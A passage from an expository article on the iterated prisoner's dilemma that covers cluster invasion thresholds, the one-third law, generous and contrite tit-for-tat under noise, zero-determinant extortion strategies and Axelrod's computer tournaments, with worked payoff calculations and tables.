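At w = 0.9 the two thresholds are close in value, but x* is a share of the population and p is a share of the newcomers' own interactions. Consider 100 tit-for-tat players among a million people. If they scatter, each meets another about once in 10,000 interactions and averages 9.002 points, so they die out. If they have a tenth of their interactions with one another, they average 11.1 points and grow by about 11 per cent per generation. If they kept up that fraction, they would reach 1/17 of the population after roughly 65 generations, and from then on they could spread even if they mixed at random.

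Axelrod gives the example of a business school teacher who trains students to have the firms they join cooperate first and then reciprocate. The lesson benefits them if they stay close enough together that about 5 per cent of their firms' dealings are with one another. He also speculates that reciprocity in the United States Congress began among small groups of representatives who shared boarding houses in the early nineteenth century. Clusters also form when players interact only with their neighbours on a lattice or network.

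At w = 0.9, a defector who has a fraction q of their interactions with tit-for-tat players earns 10 + 4q points, so tit-for-tat spreads only if 21p − 1 > 4q. Axelrod's condition sets q at zero, which assumes that the cluster doesn't affect the defectors' scores. With random pairing, p and q both equal x, tit-for-tat's share of the population, so tit-for-tat spreads only if x is above 1/17. A growing cluster needs a somewhat higher p than a tiny one because defectors exploit it more often.

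For games with a median length of 200 rounds, Axelrod says that one interaction in a thousand with a fellow reciprocator is enough for reciprocators to displace defectors. His value of w, 0.99654, gives about 1.7 in a thousand, which is still small enough that the correction does not affect his argument.

His claim about short games is more doubtful. He says that at w = 1/2, any p above 1/5 is enough for the invasion to succeed and cooperation to emerge. That is enough for the cluster to grow, but tit-for-tat isn't stable at that w. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating would earn 6.7 points, while the others earn 6.

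At w = 0.4, a cluster with p = 0.3 averages 1.97 points against the defectors' 1.67. But if the group fills the population and players then meet at random, a lone defector earns 5.7 points and the tit-for-tat players earn 5. At w = 0 there is only one round, so tit-for-tat just means cooperating and there is no chance to retaliate. A cluster can still enter if p is above 1/3, because the cooperators meet each other often enough, but they lose this advantage once they mix freely with defectors.

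### Which newcomers need the smallest cluster

Any strategy M can invade a population of defectors D in a cluster if

p > [V(D, D) − V(M, D)] / [V(M, M) − V(M, D)],

provided M earns more with its own kind than defectors earn with each other. The required p is lowest for strategies that do as well as possible both with their own kind and against defectors. At w = 0.9, several cooperative strategies compare as follows:

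| Strategy | Points with its own kind | Points against always-defect | Minimum p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 30 | 9.0 | 4.8% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30 | 8.1 | 8.7% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 30 | 4.7 | 20.8% |
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 33.3% |

All of these strategies cooperate fully with their own kind, but they differ in how often they cooperate with a defector. A tit-for-tat player cooperates once, a tit-for-two-tats player twice, and a win-stay, lose-shift player every other round.

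No strategy needs a smaller cluster than tit-for-tat to displace defectors. Players can recognise a fellow cooperator only by their moves, so one of them has to cooperate before seeing the other do so. Axelrod calls a strategy "maximally discriminating" if it eventually cooperates even when the other player never has, and after that never cooperates again with an always-defect player but always cooperates with its own kind. He proved that such strategies need the smallest cluster. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both qualify, so the result does not favour tit-for-tat's quick forgiveness over permanent retaliation.

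The timing of the first cooperative move doesn't change the minimum p. A player who defects twice, cooperates in round three and then copies the partner earns 26.2 points with their own kind and 9.19 against a defector, so the minimum is again 1/21. But waiting slows the invasion. At p = 0.1, a tit-for-tat player earns 1.1 points more than the defectors, while the player who waits earns only 0.9 more.

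### Can defectors invade in clusters?

Clustering does not help defectors against tit-for-tat. At w = 0.9, a defector earns 14 points against a tit-for-tat player but 10 against another defector, so meeting other defectors more often lowers its average. The native tit-for-tat players earn 30 points with each other.

Axelrod proved that any nice strategy that can resist a single newcomer can also resist a cluster of them. Players of a nice strategy earn R/(1 − w) from each other. Newcomers cannot earn more than that from each other, because R is greater than the average of T and S, and by assumption they do not earn more against the natives either. Their overall average lies between these two scores, so it cannot exceed what the natives earn, whatever share p of their games they play with each other.

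A cluster of reciprocators can therefore enter a population of defectors, but if w is at least 2/3, a cluster of defectors cannot enter a population of tit-for-tat players. Axelrod's theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew, which was that social evolution has a ratchet, so that cooperation can be gained but not easily lost.

The theorem applies only to natives that can already resist single newcomers, and clusters of reciprocators can enter a population without meeting that condition. Below w = 2/3, cooperation can therefore arise and then disappear again. Above 2/3, the theorem still allows newcomers to tie with the natives. Always-cooperate players tie with tit-for-tat players, so they can increase by chance. If they make up a share c of an otherwise tit-for-tat population, a lone defector earns 50c + 14(1 − c) points at w = 0.9, which exceeds the natives' 30 when c is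 above 4/9. Defection need not take over completely, because defectors exploit the always-cooperate players most, and tit-for-tat may recover as those players disappear.

Axelrod's proof also assumes that all the newcomers use the same strategy. When defectors and always-cooperate players arrive together, a defector also earns more than 30 points if more than 4/9 of its interactions are with those cooperators and the rest are with the natives. The ceiling of R/(1 − w) therefore does not apply to a mixed group, in which some members can gain at the expense of others. The defector's advantage lasts only as long as there are enough cooperators to exploit.

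*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) describes how mistakes can lead tit-for-tat players into long runs of retaliation, which always-cooperate players avoid. This makes it easy for always-cooperate players to invade a tit-for-tat population, and defectors can then invade the cooperators.

Universal defection can also break down by chance if the number of suspicious tit-for-tat players drifts upwards. At w = 0.9, once they make up 6.8 per cent of the population, a lone tit-for-tat player earns more than the defectors, even without a cluster. By comparison, always-cooperate players must exceed 44 per cent before a lone defector can enter a tit-for-tat population. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, which studies a limited set of strategies in a game where players take turns, also found that adding mutation made universal defection unstable,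 and the population moved towards grim trigger.

Bendor and Swistak found that defection is the easiest established strategy to displace, which is consistent with the threshold share, although they judged part of Axelrod's evolutionary account to be false. At w = 0.9 with random pairing, defectors must make up more than 16/17 of the population to keep tit-for-tat from spreading, and this share approaches the whole population as w approaches 1.

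### Single reciprocators in finite populations

A lone tit-for-tat player cannot spread among defectors in an infinite population, but in a finite one, a few lucky births can raise the strategy's share above the threshold. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) calculated how often this happens.

Nowak and colleagues used a Moran process with N players. A player's chance of reproducing at each step is proportional to 1 − s + s × (average score), where s measures how much the game affects reproduction. If s is zero, scores have no effect, and any single mutant takes over with probability 1/N. They say selection favours a mutant replacing the natives if its probability of taking over is higher than 1/N.

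With i tit-for-tat players in the population, let f_i and g_i be the reproductive weights of a tit-for-tat player and a defector. The probability that a single tit-for-tat player's descendants take over is

ρ = 1 / [1 + g_1/f_1 + (g_1 g_2)/(f_1 f_2) + … + (g_1 … g_(N−1))/(f_1 … f_(N−1))].

Each ratio g_i/f_i compares the chance of losing a tit-for-tat player with the chance of gaining one. While tit-for-tat is rare, the ratios are above 1 and lower the probability that it displaces defectors. Once the number of tit-for-tat players passes the threshold, the ratios fall below 1 and the later terms shrink.

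When the selection strength s is very small and the population size N is large, selection favours tit-for-tat replacing always-defect if x*, the frequency above which tit-for-tat has the higher payoff, is less than 1/3. This one-third rule is a much weaker requirement than x* = 0, which a lone mutant would need to spread in an infinite population.

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explained where the one-third comes from. Most attempted invasions fail early, so the population spends more time with few mutants than with many. In a population of size N, the expected number of steps taken from a state with j mutants is 2(N − j)/N, counting only steps that change the number of mutants. Averaged over all these steps, about one-third of a player's opponents are mutants and two-thirds are natives. Under weak selection, the mutant is favoured if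 it does better than the natives against this mix of opponents.

In a population of one-third tit-for-tat players and two-thirds defectors, at w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player averages (30 + 2 × 9)/3 = 16 points and a defector averages (14 + 2 × 10)/3 = 11.3, so selection favours tit-for-tat. At w = 2/3, both average 4.3 points, so the break-even share of tit-for-tat players, x*, is exactly 1/3. At w = 0.6, tit-for-tat averages 3.5 points and always-defect averages 3.8. Selection therefore favours a lone tit-for-tat player only when w is above 2/3, or when games last more than three rounds on average. Tit-for-tat also becomes stable against every single newcomer at w = 2/3, but the two thresholds match only by coincidence under the standard payoffs.

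The same rule applies to a lone defector among tit-for-tat players. Selection favours the defector's strategy taking over only if 1 − x* is below 1/3, which requires w to be below 5/9. When w is between 5/9 and 2/3, selection favours neither strategy replacing the other. If these are the only two strategies, weak selection therefore favours tit-for-tat once w is above 2/3. This gives the ratchet some support, but the analysis leaves out always-cooperate players and other mutants.

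In very small populations, selection favours tit-for-tat only if games are longer, because with so few rivals, lowering another player's score matters almost as much as raising one's own. Nowak and colleagues found that, with the standard payoffs, games must last more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three and more than 6.75 in a population of four. Selection never favours tit-for-tat in a population of two, where a defector's only rival is the tit-for-tat player they exploit. Over ten rounds, the defector earns 14 points and the tit-for-tat player earns 9.

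Very large populations also work against tit-for-tat, because luck rarely carries a single mutant over the threshold. At w = 0.9 and s = 0.001, the formula gives these chances:

| Population size | Chance of takeover compared with 1/N |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.2 times |
| 1,000 | 2.7 times |
| 10,000 | 5.0 times |
| 100,000 | 0.9 times |

Taylor and colleagues found the same pattern in another game with two stable strategies, where the threshold is 2/9 and scores count in full. Selection favours the mutant strategy replacing the other only in populations of 10 to 76 players. In larger populations, selection favours neither strategy replacing the other, even though 2/9 is below 1/3.

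The one-third rule therefore holds only when selection is weak enough for the population size. Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that as N × s grows, the threshold must fall further below 1/3 for selection to favour the mutant. The calculation also assumes a constant population size. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* (2018) suggests that there may be no similar rule when the size varies.

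A lone reciprocator usually dies out, even when selection favours it. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives it a 0.013 chance of taking over a population of 100 defectors, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. In a population without clusters, many single reciprocators may therefore arise and die out before cooperation becomes established.

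## How much forgiveness a population with greedy players can afford

A single accidental defection can keep two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other for many rounds. Forgiving some defections stops this retaliation but also benefits always-defect players. Theorists usually study the problem by comparing average points per round in very long games, where w is close to 1 and the first round hardly matters.

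### What one mistake does

In this game between two tit-for-tat players, player A defects by mistake in round 3 and again in round 6:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player A's move | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D |
| Player B's move | C | C | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Points to A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Points to B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

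After the first mistake, the players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points each. In round 6, A defects by mistake, and both players then defect for 1 point a round until someone makes a third mistake. If B had cooperated by mistake in that round instead, both would have gone back to cooperating. These two mistakes are equally likely, so over a long game the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Each player averages 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 points. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives the general formula as (R + S + T + P)/4.

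The mistake rate does not appear in that formula. Accordingly, *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Rarer mistakes only delay the decline. If one move in a hundred is a mistake, a tit-for-tat player paired with another expects 2.99 points in round 1, 2.90 in round 10, 2.58 in round 50 and 2.38 in round 100. Forgiveness can therefore recover little in short games. At w = 0.9, the expected total is 29.0 instead of 30, a loss of 3 per cent, whereas at w = 0.99 it is 253 instead of 300.

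### The largest safe forgiveness

A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. When one of two generous players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until one of them forgives the other. This lasts 1/q rounds on average, counting the mistake, which is ten rounds at q = 0.1 and three at q = 1/3. With mistakes in 1 per cent of moves, two generous players average 2.91 points per round at q = 0.1 and 2.97 at q = 1/3, while two strict tit-for-tat players average 2.25.

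A higher q repairs mistakes faster but weakens the deterrent. The limit comes from the same two temptations as in Axelrod and Hamilton's proof. A single defection still gains T − R = 2 points, but the loss of R − S = 3 in the next round now follows only with probability 1 − q. Defecting once doesn't pay if 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1/3. A partner who always defects averages qT + (1 − q)P = 1 + 4q points. That is no more than the 3 points from cooperating if q is at most 1/2. The largest safe forgiveness is the smaller of the two limits:

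q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

Brembs takes this formula from Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 work. Molander had already concluded that some unconditional generosity could repair tit-for-tat without exposing the player to exploitation.

Shorter games leave less room for forgiveness, because retaliation happens only if there is another round. The first condition becomes 3w(1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1 − 2/(3w). The limit on q is 0.26 at w = 0.9 and zero at w = 2/3, where strict tit-for-tat only just deters a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating.

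### What defectors take from generous players

The limit of 1/3 protects a population in which nearly everyone is already generous, but it does not cover how generous players fare when many of their partners always defect. At q = 1/3, a generous player in a very long game against a defector cooperates in a third of the rounds and averages 0.67 points per round, while the defector averages 2.33.

Suppose that a share x of the population is generous, the rest always defect, players meet at random, and mistakes are rare enough to ignore. The average scores are

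generous: 3x + (1 − q)(1 − x)

always-defect: (1 + 4q)x + (1 − x).

Generous players earn more when x(2 − 4q) is greater than q(1 − x), which makes the threshold share

x* = q/(2 − 3q).

| Chance of forgiving a defection (q) | Points from a defector | Points to the defector | Threshold share x* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (strict tit-for-tat) | 1.00 | 1.00 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 5.9% |
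| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 14.3% |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 33.3% |
| 1/2 or more | 0.50 or less | 3.00 or more | none |

Always-cooperate is the case q = 1, and its players earn less than defectors whatever their share of the population. Strict tit-for-tat's threshold is only about 0.8 per cent when 1 per cent of moves are mistakes. This is because its players, though they retaliate against each other after mistakes, still earn 2.25 points from each other, more than twice what defectors earn from each other.

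Clustering lowers the share of the population that generous players need, but more forgiving players still need more contact with one another. A small generous group can grow among defectors if its members have more than q/(2 + q) of their interactions with one another, which is 1/21 at q = 0.1 and 1/7 at q = 1/3. Cooperation can sometimes survive with more generosity when players interact only with neighbours on a lattice than when they mix freely.

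A generous population that has passed its threshold may still lose ground to stricter players. Suppose 1 per cent of moves are mistakes and a single strict tit-for-tat player joins a population of generous players and defectors. After a mistake, the newcomer and a generous player retaliate for longer than two generous players would, but the newcomer loses less to defectors. If the generous players use q = 0.1, the newcomer earns more than they do once defectors make up about 35 per cent of the population. That share falls to 9 per cent at q = 0.2 and 0.2 per cent at q = 1/3. Forgiving as much as the formula allows is therefore practical only where defectors are almost gone.

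The value of q that does best among reciprocators is therefore a poor one for entering a greedy population. Strict tit-for-tat enters easily but then loses a quarter of the reward for cooperation to feuds, so in many simulations it spreads first and more generous players replace it later.

### Repairing mistakes without pardoning defectors

Generous players forgive at random, so they forgive a persistent defector as often as a partner who defected by mistake. Contrite tit-for-tat players keep track of who was at fault and accept one retaliation for their own mistakes. After a mistake, two contrite players take two rounds to return to cooperation, and they average 2.98 points a round when 1 per cent of moves are mistakes. Against always-defect, a contrite player has nothing to make amends for, so it defects like a strict tit-for-tat player and earns 1 point a round.

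Whether contrition avoids the trade-off depends on the partner. If a strict tit-for-tat player defects by mistake against a contrite one, the contrite player retaliates, the other copies the retaliation, and the feud continues. Contrition also requires the players to agree on what happened. If B misreads A's cooperation as a defection, B retaliates, believing it is justified, and A sees an unprovoked attack. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against partners who had not adapted to mistakes, and contrite tit-for-tat even more effective at restoring cooperation with partners who had.

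Win-stay, lose-shift players repeat their move after receiving T or R and change it after P or S. If one of two such players defects by mistake, that player receives 5 points and defects again, while the partner receives nothing and switches to defection. Both then receive 1 point, both switch, and cooperation resumes. The repair always takes two rounds, but because one of them is mutual defection, each mistake lowers the pair's combined score by 5 points under the standard payoffs, compared with an average of 3 for generous players at q = 1/3.

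Unlike tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift prevents unconditional cooperators from drifting into the population and making it vulnerable to defectors. After one accidental defection against an always-cooperate player, a win-stay, lose-shift player keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. Over a long game, it averages 4 points per round, while the always-cooperate player averages 1.5.

A win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates with a defector every other round, so it averages 0.5 points and the defector averages (T + P)/2 = 3, the same as a win-stay, lose-shift player earns against another. The standard payoffs are therefore on the borderline between resisting defectors and yielding to them, and mistakes give defectors the advantage. By Imhof and colleagues' formulas, mistakes in 1 per cent of moves reduce the score of win-stay, lose-shift players against each other to 2.95, but a defector's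 score against them only to 2.985.

A small change to the rule makes the population resistant to defectors again. Brembs cites a version whose players cooperate after mutual defection with a probability of 0.995. Lowering this to 0.9 widens the margin, because a defector then averages 2.89 points, while the established players still average about 2.94 with mistakes in 1 per cent of moves. But even without mistakes, such players out-earn defectors only once they make up about 82 per cent of the population, so they have almost no chance of founding a cooperative population, though they can defend one.

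| Strategy | With its own kind (1% mistakes) | Against always-defect | Threshold share, ignoring mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.00 | almost 0 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1.00 | almost 0 |
| Generous, q = 0.1 | 2.91 | 0.90 | 5.9% |
| Generous, q = 1/3 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 33.3% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.50 | none |
| Always-cooperate | 2.99 | 0 | none |

Win-stay, lose-shift does better when the cost of cooperating is lower. Many models use the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. Players who cooperate with each other earn b − c per round, while a defector averages b/2 against a win-stay, lose-shift player. The strategy therefore resists defection if b − c > b/2, or b > 2c. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* found that always-defect becomes the most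 common strategy as the cost approaches half the benefit. At low costs, random forgiveness increased cooperation among players who remember only the partner's last move. It did not help players who also remember their own, because win-stay, lose-shift already did best.

Imhof and colleagues calculated how generosity fares when all these types compete. In a population of 10,000, rare mutations kept introducing always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat. With c = 1, the population spent the following shares of its time with everyone using one of two strategies:

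| | q = 0.1 | q = 1/3 | q = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = 1.5: generous tit-for-tat | 63% | 4% | 1% |
| b = 1.5: always-defect | 36% | 95% | 98% |
| b = 2: generous tit-for-tat | 67% | 49% | 6% |
| b = 2: always-defect | 30% | 46% | 89% |

In the donation game with c = 1, both limits on safe forgiveness equal 1 − c/b, which is 1/3 when b is 1.5 and 1/2 when b is 2. In each case, players who forgave at that limit nearly vanished, and those who forgave one defection in ten (q = 0.1) did best. The threshold share, above which generous players outscore defectors, explains most of this. At b = 2, it is 11 per cent of the population when q is 0.1, 50 per cent when q is 1/3, and 100 per cent when q is 1/2. Win-stay, lose-shift dominated the population over 90 per cent of the time at every q when b was 2.5.

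### Extortion

Always-defect is a crude form of greed, since a reciprocator soon stops cooperating with it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found subtler strategies that make cooperation the partner's best reply and still take most of the gains. An extortioner with factor χ ensures that its average score exceeds the mutual-defection payoff P by χ times as much as the partner's does, however the partner plays.

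For χ = 3, the extortioner calculates their probability of cooperating next from both players' points in the last round. They subtract 1 from each player's points to get the two surpluses, then subtract three times the partner's surplus from their own and divide by 26. If they just cooperated, the probability is 1 plus this result. If they just defected, it is the result itself.

| Last round (extortioner, partner) | Own surplus minus 3 × partner's | Chance of cooperating next |
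| --- | --- | --- |
| C, C | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the extortioner's previous move (1 or 0) from the number in the last column gives the expected change in its cooperation. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a player cannot switch from cooperation to defection twice without switching back in between. The middle column is 26 times the change, so it also averages zero, and the extortioner's average surplus is therefore three times the partner's. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a proof along these lines. Press and Dyson's proof sets a determinant to zero, so they called the whole family zero-determinant strategies.

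A partner who always defects brings both players down to 1 point. A partner who always cooperates gets 1.91, the most a partner can get, while the extortioner gets 3.73 because it still defects in four rounds out of eleven. In Press and Dyson's numerical experiments with a factor of 5, partners who kept adjusting their strategy to raise their own score always ended up at the extortioner's maximum, with 1.59 points against 3.94. A higher factor is not always worth demanding, because the partner's reward for cooperating shrinks towards nothing as the factor grows. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family with a factor of 1, so both players get the same average score.

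A partner who understands the situation can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, until the extortioner offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with extortionate or generous co-players. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous co-players did, because people cooperated less with them. Resistance makes sense only against an opponent who might give in, and *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortioners earned more than generous co-players in sufficiently long games whose participants knew they faced a computer.

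### When extortion gives way to generosity

A successful strategy spreads, so its users meet one another more often, which hurts extortioners. When two extortioners with factor 3 meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. Each surplus must then be nine times itself, so both are zero. Each player in a population of extortioners therefore earns 1 point a round, the same as in a population of defectors.

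The following table shows how other players fare against an extortioner with factor 3, ignoring mistakes:

| Partner | Points to the partner | Points to the extortioner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always-defect, tit-for-tat or another extortioner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Always-cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A single generous player can invade a population of extortioners because it earns 1.54 points against them, while they earn only 1 from each other. It succeeds even though it scores less than its opponent in every match. Extortioners cannot invade a generous population, because they earn 2.62 points from generous players, who earn 3 from each other. Generosity therefore works well against greedy players who respond to cooperation, although it is ruinous against unconditional defectors.

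Extortioners can invade only always-cooperate players. The two types can coexist, with five cooperators to every four extortioners in this example, but a defector would earn more than either.

Hilbe and colleagues concluded that extortion helps cooperation evolve in large populations but does not last there. Extortioners score the same as defectors in a population of defectors, so their numbers can drift upwards, and win-stay, lose-shift players can then replace them. When the researchers allowed every strategy that remembers one round, selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten players, where outscoring a partner matters most.

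Extortion can last in larger populations if the two players always come from separate groups, such as hosts and the microbes that live in them, because extortioners then never meet each other. The extortioners must also be slow to change, because once their partners cooperate unconditionally, they would gain even more by always defecting, which would end the arrangement. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, hosts that evolved more slowly than their symbionts received more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average.

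In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied generous strategies, which use R (the payoff for mutual cooperation) instead of P (the payoff for mutual defection) as the baseline for comparing scores. When cooperation breaks down, the generous player's score falls further below R than the partner's, by a fixed ratio. In simulations of 100 players limited to zero-determinant strategies, populations that began with extortionate strategies moved to generous ones. When every strategy with a memory of one round could appear, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

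Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant would be. Under weak selection in a population of N players, a generous strategy is robust only if the player's loss is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times the partner's. This maximum ratio is 1 for two players, so a robust strategy can't be generous in a population that small. The ratio rises to 1.25 for three players and 1.73 for ten, and it approaches 2 in large populations.

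The factor of 2 comes from the one-third law, which weights encounters with natives twice as heavily as encounters with mutants. The most dangerous mutant exploits the natives but cooperates fully with its own kind, so natives resist invasion if they lose at most twice as much per encounter as the mutants do.

This test gives a much stricter limit than 1/3 for generous tit-for-tat with the standard payoffs. A partner who defects once and then cooperates loses 3(1 − q) − 2 = 1 − 3q points. The generous player loses 3 in the first round and recovers 2 by retaliating with probability 1 − q, for a net loss of 1 + 2q. This is at most twice the partner's loss only if q is no greater than 1/8. At q = 1/3 the partner loses nothing, so mutants who cooperate with each other can exploit the natives without losing points. At q = 1/8, generous players need only 7.7 per cent of the population to outscore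 defectors.

Stewart and Plotkin's results apply to two-player games with fixed payoffs. *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (2021) found that generous strategies nearly disappeared in ten-player games. The University of Pennsylvania's *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness* reports that Stewart and Plotkin's later work found selfish strategies can be more successful when the available payoffs vary.

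### Which reactive strategies can sustain themselves

*Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) identifies all the strategies that respond only to the partner's last move and are best replies to themselves. When everyone uses such a strategy, nobody gains by changing alone, so it forms a symmetric Nash equilibrium. The result covers very long games that are additive, meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of one amount set by their own move and another set by the partner's, as in the donation game.

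In the donation game, the list has three classes. Let p be the chance that a player cooperates after their partner cooperates, and q the chance that they cooperate after their partner defects.

- Players who cooperate with each other have p = 1 and q of at most 1 − c/b.
- Players who defect against each other have q = 0 and p of at most c/b.
- Players who do some of both have p − q = c/b. Every partner gets the same score from them, so they are called equalizers.

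In an additive game, it is enough to check always-cooperate and always-defect, because at least one of them is a best reply to any reactive strategy. The standard payoffs are not additive, since T + S is 5 and R + P is 4. With these payoffs, partners who alternate between cooperating and defecting limit q to 1/3. Checking always-defect alone would wrongly suggest that q = 1/2 is safe.

Lesigang and colleagues' theorem also covers games with more than two moves. In one example, a player who cooperates fully loses 1 point and gives the partner 3, while a player who cooperates moderately loses 0.5 and gives 2. Players who want to sustain full cooperation can answer a defection with full cooperation up to two-thirds of the time, or with moderate cooperation every time. Either way, a persistent defector averages at most 2 points per round, the same as each player earns from steady full cooperation.

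A strategy can be an equilibrium and still be rare in an evolving population. Lesigang and colleagues simulated this three-move game with 100 players who imitated successful strategies and occasionally tried random ones. Moderate cooperation prevailed when the benefit of full cooperation was only a little above 2, and full cooperation took over as the benefit rose. Equalizers rarely lasted because mutants invaded them more often than they invaded any other class. In the donation game, generous tit-for-tat at its limit of q = 1 − c/b is itself an equalizer. A greedy newcomer earns as much against players who forgive that much as they earn against each other, so selection does not act against it.

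## Computer tournaments and what their results depend on

In 1979 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, played them against one another and ranked them by points. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a larger tournament soon afterwards. The two victories made it famous, but researchers still argue about how much they depended on which other programs entered.

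### Axelrod's two tournaments

Entrants from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology submitted fourteen programs to the first tournament. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against Random, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times and averaged the scores. Two programs that cooperated throughout a game would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200 each.

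Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest program entered. It averaged 504.5 points per game, just ahead of a program by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi with 500.4. The top eight programs were all nice, at least until the last two rounds, and averaged between 472 and 504. The best of the other programs averaged 401.

The nice programs did well mainly because there were so many of them. Each earned about 600 points per game in its eight games against nice programs, including one against its own copy. These games alone contributed about 320 points to its average over fifteen games. The eight programs' rankings relative to each other depended on the other seven games, where tit-for-tat earned more than any other nice program.

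Much of that advantage came from a single opponent. The psychologist Leslie Downing's program estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate in response to cooperation and to defection, then chose the moves with the highest expected score. It started with estimates for a partner that ignored its moves. Defection is the best reply to such a partner, so the program defected in the first two rounds. Because tit-for-tat copied each move, the program's estimates came to favor cooperation, and tit-for-tat earned 597 points against it. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program also scored well this way, but the other six nice programs earned between 158 and 309 points.

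Tit-for-tat never outscores an opponent in their match. In this tournament, it tied on average with eight of its fifteen opponents, including a copy of itself, and finished between one and five points behind the other seven. It won the tournament because its losses were small and many of its games produced high scores for both players.

For the second tournament, Axelrod sent entrants a detailed analysis of the first and advertised in magazines for computer hobbyists. He received 62 entries from six countries and added Random, for a total of 63. To prevent players from planning for a known last round, he announced that each round would be the last with a probability of 0.00346, which gives a median game of 200 rounds. He actually drew five lengths in advance (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used them for every pair. The average was 151 rounds, so two players who always cooperated would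 each average 453 points per game.

Anyone could have submitted tit-for-tat this time, but only Rapoport did. It averaged 434.7 points, less than one point ahead of the runner-up. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

The two tournaments rewarded different amounts of forgiveness. Tit-for-two-tats would have won the first with an average of 532 points, but nobody submitted it, although Axelrod had sent it to the entrants as a sample program. Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th because some other entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving partners.

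### Why greedy entries did badly

Joss, named after the Swiss mathematician who submitted it to the first tournament, played tit-for-tat except that it defected one time in ten after its partner cooperated. In one game against tit-for-tat, both programs cooperated for five rounds, and then Joss defected. They took turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do after a mistake, until Joss made another unprovoked defection in round 25. Both then defected for the remaining 175 rounds. Joss won the game by 241 points to 236, but each program would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout. Joss came twelfth in the tournament, with an average of 304 points per game.

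Tester, an entry in the second tournament, was more careful. It defected in the first round to see how its partner would respond. If the partner ever retaliated, Tester cooperated once and then played tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise, it cooperated in rounds two and three and then alternated between defecting and cooperating. Tit-for-two-tats never retaliated against this pattern, so it earned about 227 points against Tester, or 1.5 per round. Tit-for-tat retaliated in round two and earned 452.

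Tester exploited the most forgiving programs but came only 46th, because its opening defection lost it points against less forgiving ones. Against the nice program ranked 35th, tit-for-tat earned 453 points and Tester about 161, little more than the 151 for mutual defection.

Another program, Tranquilizer, usually cooperated for a dozen or more rounds before defecting unprovoked, then defected more often if its partner tolerated it. While it averaged at least 2.25 points a round, it never defected in more than a quarter of rounds. With this caution, it finished 27th. Tester and Tranquilizer each did better than tit-for-tat against fewer than a third of the programs.

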